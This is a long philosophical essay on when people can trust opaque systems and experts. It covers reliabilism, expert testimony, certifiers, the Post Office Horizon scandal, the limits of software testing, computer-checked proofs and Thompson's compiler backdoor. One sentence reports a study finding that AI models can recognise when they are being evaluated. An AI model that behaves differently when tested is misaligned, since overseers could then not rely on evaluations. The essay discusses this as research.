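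Humphreys has recently objected to reliabilism in this way. He calls such failures "statistically insignificant but serious errors", or SIS-errors, and argues that even if they are rare, they should make people withdraw their judgement that an algorithm is reliable. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) replies by setting out conditions meant to prevent SIS-errors.

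Humphreys seems right that counting errors is not enough. But one terrible error may not always be reason to stop relying on a system, since human pharmacists occasionally make tenfold errors too. It depends on what the error reveals. If a nurse typed a weight of 40 kilograms instead of 4, the hospital should mainly worry about how it enters weights. If the record was correct and the system treated a newborn like an adult, there is good reason to doubt its other doses for newborns. A maximum dose for each drug and weight would stop many tenfold errors without anyone having to follow the calculation, though someone has to foresee the kind of error to set the limit.

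*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three broader challenges. One is to explain how the properties that supposedly make a system reliable can warrant beliefs about its results. An excellent team may have written the dosing software, but that supports trusting today's dose only if the team took care over the relevant part. Durán compares his indicators to what makes a microscope reliable, such as the laws of optics and the skill of its users, but he chooses not to explain how an indicator confers reliability. A simpler answer is that an indicator doesn't confer reliability and is only evidence of it, which can be strong or weak.

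People may also be unable to assess an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. The microscope example supports this, since people trust microscopes partly because of what they know about lenses. One of Durán's own indicators is the scientific knowledge built into an algorithm, and someone needs to know something about the algorithm's internals to confirm that this knowledge is there. Schmidt and Blatt, citing Alvarado, say that external evidence can reduce the need for transparency but not remove it. Reliabilists can accept this, because knowing broadly how a system works requires much less than checking every step, which is what the sceptic demanded.

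Alvarado's remaining challenge, opacity about errors, is probably the hardest to answer. Reliabilism can give the pharmacist a reason to rely on the system less after an overdose, but it does not help the supplier find the fault or check whether a repair has removed it. Similarly, the astronomers know that their simulations of Sagittarius A\* fail, but not what to change. External evidence can therefore justify relying on an opaque system while it works, yet leave people with little idea of what to do when it fails.

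### Are other people black boxes too?

The demand for transparency may be misguided. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) concludes that trust has arguably never required transparency, because people trust one another in every sense of the word without seeing into one another's minds. He thinks people can also trust an opaque military system in several of these senses. They could call it capable and reliable if it did its job in every test, and they might even call it ethical if it held back whenever a target was unclear.

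The pharmacist has trusted colleagues for fifteen years without knowing how their brains do arithmetic, which is a good argument against von Eschenbach's claim that transparency is necessary for trust. But people are opaque only in some ways. A colleague who has calculated a dose can show her his working, and she can check it even if it doesn't accurately describe what went on in his head. If his reason is bad, she can argue with him, and he may change how he calculates the next dose. Some software can also show its working, but for many opaque systems nobody can produce steps that a person could check and that the system actually follows.

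The comparison is even weaker for predicting mistakes. Her colleagues have minds and training similar to her own, so she has a good idea of how they go wrong. They misplace a decimal point or get careless at the end of a shift, but hardly any of them would forget that a newborn is smaller than an adult. If a colleague handles ten difficult orders well, she can reasonably expect him to manage the easy ones. She can infer less from the same ten successes by an opaque program, because it might get the difficult orders right and then fail on an easy one.

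One advantage of software is that the hospital could test it on 10,000 orders in an afternoon, which it couldn't do with a colleague. But ten pharmacists rarely make the same mistake on the same day, while a fault in the software could affect every hospital that uses it.

Wood agrees that machines are not trustworthy the way people are. He proposes that users think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, much as soldiers handle military dogs, and learn through long familiarity to tell when something is wrong. Experienced pilots seem to develop this feel for their aircraft. But familiarity can increase trust more than it increases knowledge. Wood notes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and concedes that the owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do.

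A pharmacist can trust a colleague without knowing him. She would let a stranger with a pharmacy licence cover her counter, although she has never checked how the licensing board examined him.

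## How can outsiders judge a system through experts and institutions?

When a hospital buys a dosing system, nobody on the purchasing committee can read the code, so the committee asks consultants, looks for certificates and finds out what other hospitals use. The committee learns what other people think of the system, but it can't fully check those people either.

### Knowledge that nobody holds alone

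Scientists depend on one another in a similar way. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics experiment whose results were published under 99 names. Physicists spent about fifty person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps fifty more collecting data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group spent some sixty person-years analysing about a third of the data. At that rate, a single physicist would have needed around 280 years for the whole experiment, and one of the 99 expected a better technique to overtake the result within three years.

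Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig represents this kind of dependence as a chain of five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

The conclusion *p* depends on both *m* and *n*, but nobody in the chain has the evidence for both. Hardwig suggests that either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Anyone who rejects both descriptions has to say that much of modern science is not knowledge.

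More controversially, Hardwig thinks that people who rely on an expert have a good reason for their belief but no evidence for it. Suppose a toxicologist tells the pharmacist that a drug damages the kidneys. He has studies that show the damage, while she has evidence only that he knows what he is talking about. Her believing him does not strengthen the case against the drug, and it could not replace the studies if nobody had done them.

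Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this claim and thinks people can admit how much they depend on experts without accepting Hardwig's paradoxes. Almassi seems right. The toxicologist would have been less likely to give the warning if the drug were harmless, so his warning is evidence for anyone who hasn't read the studies. Hardwig's argument is still a useful caution against counting the same evidence twice. Someone who knows the studies well learns little more from the warning, and if the pharmacist repeats it to ten colleagues, they do not have ten more reasons to avoid the drug.

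Whether trust adds to evidence or replaces it therefore depends on what the trusting person knows about the source. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that trust is often more basic than data, because scientists can get the best data only by trusting colleagues. Their trust gives them access to evidence but doesn't create any. A reader of the physics paper has some grounds for thinking its authors are honest and competent, since referees read it and a rival group might expose a mistake. To that extent, their report is evidence. If the reader is more certain than those grounds allow, trust is taking the place of missing evidence.

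### Choosing between experts

Hardwig wrote in 1991 that such trust must be at least partly blind. Goldman, whose account of reliable processes Durán and Formanek adapted, replied in *Experts* (2001) that outsiders can often find out enough to prefer one expert to another. Suppose the supplier's chief engineer says a new version of the dosing software is safe for newborns, and an outside consultant says it isn't. The pharmacist cannot test the software herself, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her decide whom to believe.

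She can listen to their arguments. Much of what they say will be "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims that only an expert can tell are true or false. But she may notice that the consultant answers every point the engineer makes, while the engineer never answers the consultant's. This is a weak sign that the consultant knows more, since a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than he is. Even if the consultant does know more, the consultant may still be wrong about this version.

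She can also count how many other experts agree with each of them. Suppose she thinks the new version is as likely to be safe as not, and that an expert is three times as likely to call it safe if it is safe as if it isn't. One endorsement should then raise her estimate from 50% to 75%. An equally good expert who examines the software independently and agrees should raise it to 90%. But if he simply repeats what the other said, her estimate should stay at 75%. In general, if *H* is the claim that the software is safe, and *X* and *Y* are the two endorsements, then *Y* adds support only if

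P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*).

A second expert's endorsement adds evidence that the software is safe only if, once the first expert has endorsed it, the second is more likely to do so if it is safe than if it isn't. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group that follows a leader. If twenty hospitals chose the system because they had all read the supplier's test report, their choices give the pharmacist only the supplier's opinion.

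Outsiders can also consider degrees, licences and ratings from other experts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. She can infer from the consultant's doctorate that he knows what his field teaches, but not whether anyone in the field knows how to predict software errors in newborns' doses. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less expertise.

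She can ask what each expert stands to gain. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The pharmacist should therefore give the engineer's assurance less weight than the same assurance from someone with nothing to sell. The figures do not show which studies were wrong, though, and companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs. Hardwig observes that suspicions of bias matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments.

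Finally, the pharmacist can look at the experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Likewise, if the consultant warned two years ago that an update would mishandle certain orders, she can find out whether it did. Once she has confirmed that some experts are reliable, she has a reason to trust the people they trained or recommend.

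Outsiders often can't get experts' track records, as Goldman admits. A juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right before. Records also help only if non-experts can eventually see whether the expert was right. A tenfold overdose usually becomes apparent, but a slightly low dose might never be noticed on the ward, so an expert who kept missing such errors would seem to have an excellent record.

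*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman. It accepts that novices should not try to settle a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them a better-justified view. That may be true of a juror who can't postpone a verdict, but a hospital doesn't always have to decide which expert is right. It can keep the old version for newborns until somebody resolves the disagreement.

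### Meeting the people who represent a system

Most people meet a system's representatives, such as a nurse, a bank clerk or a flight attendant, but never hear two experts argue about it. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens called the places where the public meets these representatives "access points". He used the term "expert systems" for the technical and professional knowledge that organises much of modern life, such as medicine, construction and air travel, rather than for the computer programs of the same name. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders she has never met.

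Giddens thought that people at an access point, where they meet someone who represents a system, are mainly trusting the system, but that this person can strengthen or damage their trust. Nervous passengers, for example, take comfort from a cabin crew's practised calm. He also thought professionals had reasons to keep some of their work out of sight. Patients might be alarmed to see how many small slips and improvisations an ordinary operation involves.

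This explains how people come to trust systems they know little about, but it also suggests that they often do so on poor evidence. The crew would probably be just as calm if a mechanic had fitted the wrong part to the engine the night before. Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust also implies that many people who come to an access point never considered an alternative.

An access point is more useful to outsiders if their reports reach someone who can act on them. If a parent tells a nurse that a child seems too sleepy after a dose, the nurse can tell the pharmacist, who can tell the supplier, who can warn other hospitals. If the nurse can only reassure the parent, a fault can continue for months.

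### What a certificate is worth

A certificate lets outsiders judge the certifier instead of the system. This helps if the certifier is easier to judge, perhaps because it has a long public record.

How much outsiders can learn from a certificate depends on how often unsafe systems get one. Suppose 80% of the dosing systems on the market are safe. A strict certifier passes 95% of the safe systems and 5% of the unsafe ones, so about 99% of the systems it certifies are safe. A lenient certifier passes all the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones, so only about 82% of the systems it certifies are safe. That is barely higher than the 80% for the whole market, yet the two certificates might look identical on a supplier's website.

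Who pays a certifier can affect how strict it is. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that they later downgraded sharply. Investors who could not assess thousands of mortgages themselves had relied on these ratings, which were often much less informative than they thought.

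Buyers also need to know what the certifier examined. Some certificates cover only how a company manages its work, for instance whether it keeps records and follows up complaints. A supplier could deserve one and still have a wrong formula for premature babies. A certificate for last year's software may be weak evidence about this year's.

Certifiers usually depend on other people too. The pharmacist might trust the purchasing committee, which trusts a certifier, which trusts a laboratory, which trusts the supplier's data. Hardwig points out that such a chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If everyone in it has passed on the supplier's summary, then no matter how many organizations have endorsed the document, the pharmacist has only the supplier's word.

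Even a good chain becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of its four links has a 95% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, the whole chain has about an 81% chance of being sound. Adding another inspector who reads the existing reports would not help much. It would be better if someone with no stake in the sale tested the system separately, published the results, and was told when a certified system failed.

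### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as self-employed agents, recorded each transaction at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster repay it.

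Some of these shortfalls did not exist, because software faults had produced wrong totals. In 2015, for example, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 cash transfer four times, which left the accounts of a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, wrong by £24,000.

A subpostmaster could count the money in her till, but she had only Horizon's figure for how much should be there. If the two amounts differed, she could not easily tell whether the cause was a software fault, theft or her own mistake. Fujitsu held the detailed logs and the list of known errors. She had no independent way to find out when Horizon had been wrong, so she lacked the kind of evidence Goldman considers best.

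The access point, a Post Office helpline for subpostmasters, also failed. Many subpostmasters later said that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. If that had been true, it would have been evidence against the caller, since a fault in shared software would probably affect other branches. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, evidence to the public inquiry has shown that the Post Office knew about faults that subpostmasters could not see. It did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

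Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* explains that the Post Office could bring these prosecutions itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it had an interest in defending its software. Nobody independent decided whether the evidence was good enough, a decision that an independent prosecutor has to make in most criminal cases.

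Between 2000 and 2015, the Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions. Cases brought by other bodies raise the total to more than 900. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about a hundred subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office.

The number of convictions was a warning. In the years before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year. Afterwards the average was over forty a year, with more than 700 convictions over about fifteen years. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become much more dishonest, or the new system was finding thefts that the old one had missed, or the new system was wrong. Each court saw only one defendant and one shortfall, but the Post Office had the figures and should have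 investigated the last possibility thoroughly.

### A presumption that the computer is right

The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a change in the law that made it harder for the courts to notice faulty computer evidence. Before the change, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed prosecutors to use a statement from a computer only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

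In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The Post Office had told the commission that the existing rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't.

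The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, argues that the change rested on a false assumption that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them. This may be roughly true of a pocket calculator, where the usual fault is pressing the wrong key, but Horizon could show a subpostmaster a plausible total that was thousands of pounds out.

In principle, a defendant could overturn the presumption by showing that the software might have been faulty. The prosecution then had to prove that it had worked. But the best evidence of faults was in records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. She needed those records to challenge the presumption, and without a successful challenge the Post Office did not have to prove anything about Horizon. The disclosure rules, which require prosecutors to hand over material that might help the defence, should have given her the records,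 but they depended on the Post Office obeying them.

Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly, although she was not a computer expert. The Post Office might have found a manager to say the same about Horizon. The old rule would have helped much more if courts had required a witness who knew the system's history of errors, and had let the defence question that witness about it.

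### How the faults came out

The Post Office brought in outside investigators, the forensic accounting firm Second Sight. In 2015, it dismissed them and closed its mediation scheme for subpostmasters, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recalls. An investigator can give outsiders only limited help if the organisation under investigation can end the work.

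A group of 555 subpostmasters then sued. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters proving that Horizon was to blame. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled against the Post Office. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that the version introduced in 2010 was better but still had a significant number of faults. He also found that faults had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

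He was not a software engineer, and he faced Goldman's problem because the experts on each side disagreed. But he had Fujitsu's records of known errors, and he heard the experts explain and defend their interpretations of those records. The earlier courts had mostly seen printouts and heard assurances.

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of the rest. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the government asked for views on changing it, and a later guide from Computer Weekly describes the rules on evidence as unchanged.

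The government's proposal covers evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs and fraud detectors, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is reasonable, since proving that every phone worked before using a text message would take prosecutors too much time. But the proposal also treats breathalyser readings as merely recorded, which seems harder to justify. A breathalyser calculates a number from a measurement, and the driver usually can't check it.

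The government also argues, according to DIGIT, that the Post Office cases resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new presumption could not prevent. This is partly right, because a prosecutor willing to hide a list of faults may also be willing to sign a false statement that there are none. But a duty to prove reliability would at least make the party that has the logs do the work, and somebody would have to answer for the statement. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, considers expert evidence and signed statements of truth vital for confidence in such evidence in its response, *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025). It expects that lawyers would soon agree on what proof is normally enough.

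Holding people responsible afterwards has also been slow. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reports that the board advising on compensation worries that regulators may lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

By spring 2026, one compensation scheme had paid more than £940 million to over 11,000 claimants. Some applicants no longer have any record of the shortfalls they paid for. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* describes a new process under which these applicants qualify if the evidence makes it more likely than not that a shortfall occurred. The Post Office is to help look for that evidence.

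## How far can testing and proof take the place of trust?

The subpostmasters had to take other people's word about Horizon because they couldn't check its totals. If the pharmacist could test the dosing system thoroughly enough, or had a proof that its doses were right, perhaps she wouldn't need to take anyone's word. Engineers have worked out fairly exactly how much a run of successful tests can show, but mathematicians have been arguing for fifty years about what a computer's proof can show, and the argument has recently become urgent.

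### What a clean record shows

Suppose the hospital gives the system *n* orders chosen at random, has experts check every dose, and finds no errors. If the system gets each order wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. To find the largest error rate that the hospital cannot rule out with 95% confidence, we set the chance of a clean run to 5%:

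(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 correct doses, then, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In the earlier chemotherapy example, the pharmacist needed an error rate below about 1 in 500, which would take about 1,500 correct doses to establish. The system fills that many bags in four days. Recalculating each dose by hand, at five minutes per dose, would take 125 hours, which is a lot of work but possible for a hospital.

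Aircraft makers face a much harder target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. By the same rule, with hours in place of doses, engineers would need about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. This caution is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about one chance in ten of such a failure within thirty years.

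Testing many copies of a system at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that should fail only once in 10^9 ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that someone with no prior opinion, after seeing a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who claims much more must be relying on other evidence, such as the makers' record with similar products, and they argue that this evidence is usually too weak to support a claim several orders of magnitude stronger. They conclude that no method then existed for validating such extreme reliability in complex software, and Butler and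 Finelli agree. Neither pair claims that highly reliable software is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in 1990, but engineers knew this only because so many switches had run for so long.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers normally repair software when a test reveals a fault, and they could try to predict its future reliability from how quickly it is improving. But common faults turn up first, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and found that its makers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

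A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the clean record from before the repair covers only the old version of the program. The pharmacist faces this problem every time the supplier sends an update.

With its second dosing system, the hospital could expect high reliability without enormous tests, provided that the two systems failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

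One reason is that some problems are harder than others. Suppose 1% of orders are hard, and each dosing system gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each is still wrong on one order in 1,000 overall, but both are wrong on one order in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if they failed independently. The hospital would see about fifteen such orders a year instead of one every seven years. This can happen even if the suppliers didn't copy from each other or use the same faulty records. A second system is still well worth having, but it leaves many more errors uncaught than its advertised error rate might suggest.

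Less extreme reliability targets are easier to reach. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Under British nuclear guidelines, the lowest failure rate that could be claimed for safety software was one in 10,000 demands, which about 30,000 trials without a failure would support. Plants then need separate safety mechanisms to meet any stricter target.

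Computers have also become fast enough to run huge numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this, but point out that doubts then shift to the simulator and to the "oracle", which is whatever tells the testers the right answers. The dosing system might process a million invented orders overnight. At five minutes each, the pharmacist would need more than forty working years to calculate the correct doses, so the hospital would have to get them from another program. If that program uses the same wrong formula for newborns as the dosing system, their answers will match and the tests will not reveal the error.

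### Tests and changed conditions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the hospital will use the system on the same mixture of orders as it tested. Suppose it tested 3,000 orders, 30 of them for newborns, and found no errors. The error rate across that mixture is probably below 0.1%, but the rate for newborns is only probably below about 10%. If the hospital then opens a ward for premature babies, the 10% figure is the relevant one, and even that assumes the new patients resemble the newborns in the tests. If the hospital had tested no orders for newborns, the rule would give no limit on their error rate.

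Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and hardly ever at another. Because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to make explicit claims. A purchasing committee can compare a claim like "safe for adults, with weights in kilograms, in version 4.2" with its own wards, which it couldn't do if the claim were only "safe".

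*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested. Their behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

### Checking an answer without following the search

Tests give evidence about a system's future answers, but sometimes it is better to check the answer it has just given. Suppose a patient needs seven drugs through two drip lines, and certain pairs must not share a line. If a program divides the drugs into two lists, the pharmacist can check that neither list contains a forbidden pair.

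Suppose a pharmacist uses a program to divide drugs between two lines, keeping apart those that must not share one. If the program prints only "impossible", she has to take that on trust. A *certifying algorithm* also supplies evidence for its answer. Here, the evidence might be five drugs in a ring, none of which can share a line with its neighbours. Going round the ring, the drugs have to alternate between the two lines, so the first, third and fifth go in the same line. But the fifth is next to the first, so they cannot share one. The pharmacist can see in a minute that no arrangement will work. Mathematicians have proved that whenever a division is impossible, there is such a ring with an odd number of drugs, so a correct program can always produce either a list of drugs for each line or a ring.

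Ross McConnell and colleagues survey such methods in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Two of them had developed a software library that included a program that did not use these methods. The program once reported that nobody could draw a certain network without lines crossing, and a user reported the error by sending in a drawing of the network with no crossings.

With a certificate, it doesn't matter how the program found the answer or how often it is wrong. A pharmacist who has checked the ring could accept the answer from a program that was usually wrong, as long as the list of incompatible drugs is right. Reliabilists, by contrast, justify a result by the process behind it.

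Many answers have no certificate of this kind. For example, no printout can prove that 4 milligrams is the right dose for a particular baby, because the right dose depends on how the baby's body will respond.

### The four-colour theorem

A mathematical proof may take years to find, but other mathematicians are supposed to be able to check it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that nobody could check in this way. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then worked for more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest map that needed five colours, which meant that no such map existed.

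In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not accept the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem without changing what they meant by "proof". Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can check each step themselves. They believed the crucial step of this one because they thought the computer was reliable, much as a physicist believes a reading from an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who accept certain results because their great genius, Simon, says he has checked them, and he thought an appeal to a computer had the same form.

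Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but that surveying it does not make it a proof. This seems right about proofs, but it does not refute Tymoczko's point about knowledge. Nobody knew the four-colour theorem purely by reasoning, because everyone's belief in it also depended on facts about a machine.

However, belief in traditional proofs rests on facts about people. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that people could check by hand, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A reader who accepts a long proof because several experts have checked it relies on their care and attention.

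In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version of the proof of the four colour theorem that Coq could check from beginning to end. Coq is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Readers of the 1976 proof had to trust programs written specially for that theorem. Gonthier and Werner also proved, inside Coq, that the calculations established what the theorem needed. A sceptic could now concentrate on the statement of the theorem and on Coq's core, which is fairly small and which other people had used for many other proofs.

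The new proof works like a certificate, but a machine has to check it, while the pharmacist could check the ring of drugs herself. It is no easier to survey than the old proof.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not yet released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly fourteen years to read them all.

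OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, included formal versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker that does the same job as Coq. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The rest needed human readers, and problems appeared almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) cites the mathematician Alex Townsend, who thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified results first. The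 number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty of the papers and found that Lean had verified only one.

In August, OpenAI had done something closer to what Townsend wanted. Quartz (2026) reported that the company released ten results with complete Lean proofs, none of which used "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said its staff had helped formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Readers who distrusted the company could still run Lean's proof checker themselves.

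They had little evidence for judging the unformalised results in October. Three withdrawals in a day do not give an error rate, since nobody had read most of the papers. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That would help outsiders judge what the model can do, although a model that often fails to find a proof could still be right whenever it presents one.

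A correct proof may also be of little use to readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lean could in principle certify such a proof, and mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true without learning the ideas they wanted.

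Outsiders cannot check an unpublished proof. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a framework that physicists already use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it. Until OpenAI publishes the proof, everyone else has only the company's word and, eventually, the physicists'.

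### What a formal proof leaves open

The same article describes a problem with an earlier result that did have a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model spent about 88 hours on the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen then compared the Lean code with the paper in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they contained different arguments. At one point, the two split up the same expression in different ways, and the paper relied on a published result that the Lean proof did not use.

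Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but Lean has checked only one of the proofs. A mathematician who uses a step from the paper cannot count on the Lean proof to support that step.

It would be worse if the formal statement didn't mean what people thought it meant. Suppose the supplier proves in Lean that the volume of every injection stays below a safe limit, where the volume is the dose divided by the drug's concentration. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which makes many proofs simpler. If someone enters a concentration of zero by mistake, the formal volume is zero and the theorem holds, but the real software might crash or do something else. Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof uses a different definition of division from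 the software.

Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of mismatch a more fundamental problem than mistakes in proofs. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and only people can judge whether that description is accurate. They expected better techniques to make errors in proofs much rarer but saw no similar fix for a wrong description.

A fault in the core of a proof checker could also let it accept a false theorem. People guard against this by keeping the core small and by writing separate checkers for the same proof. Hardware can also be faulty. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistent results in his research on prime numbers to a flaw in the Pentium processor, which made small errors when it divided certain numbers. Checking a proof on different kinds of processor makes such a fault very unlikely to go unnoticed.

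### Why reading the source code is not enough

Suppose the supplier finally gives the hospital its source code, and a programmer reads every line and finds nothing wrong. The hospital doesn't run those lines. It runs instructions that a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into a form the processor can execute, has produced from them. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how to use this gap to hide a trap. His method has four steps:

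1. Alter the compiler's source so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password known to the attacker.
2. Alter it again so that whenever it translates a compiler's own source, it adds both alterations.
3. Translate this altered source once, and install the resulting compiler.
4. Restore the original source, so that no trace of the alterations remains in it.

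Anyone who now reads the source of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. If they suspect the installed compiler and try to replace it by compiling the clean source, they have to use the installed compiler, which puts the trap in the new one. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could hide the same kind of trap at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the processor. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, draws the general lesson that trust in software rests on layers that no one inspects.

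A simpler version of the attack happened in 2015, when developers in China downloaded tampered copies of Apple's programming tools. The copies added hostile code to the developers' apps without changing the source code. Unlike Thompson's compiler, these tools did not reproduce themselves, so developers could fix the problem by installing clean copies.

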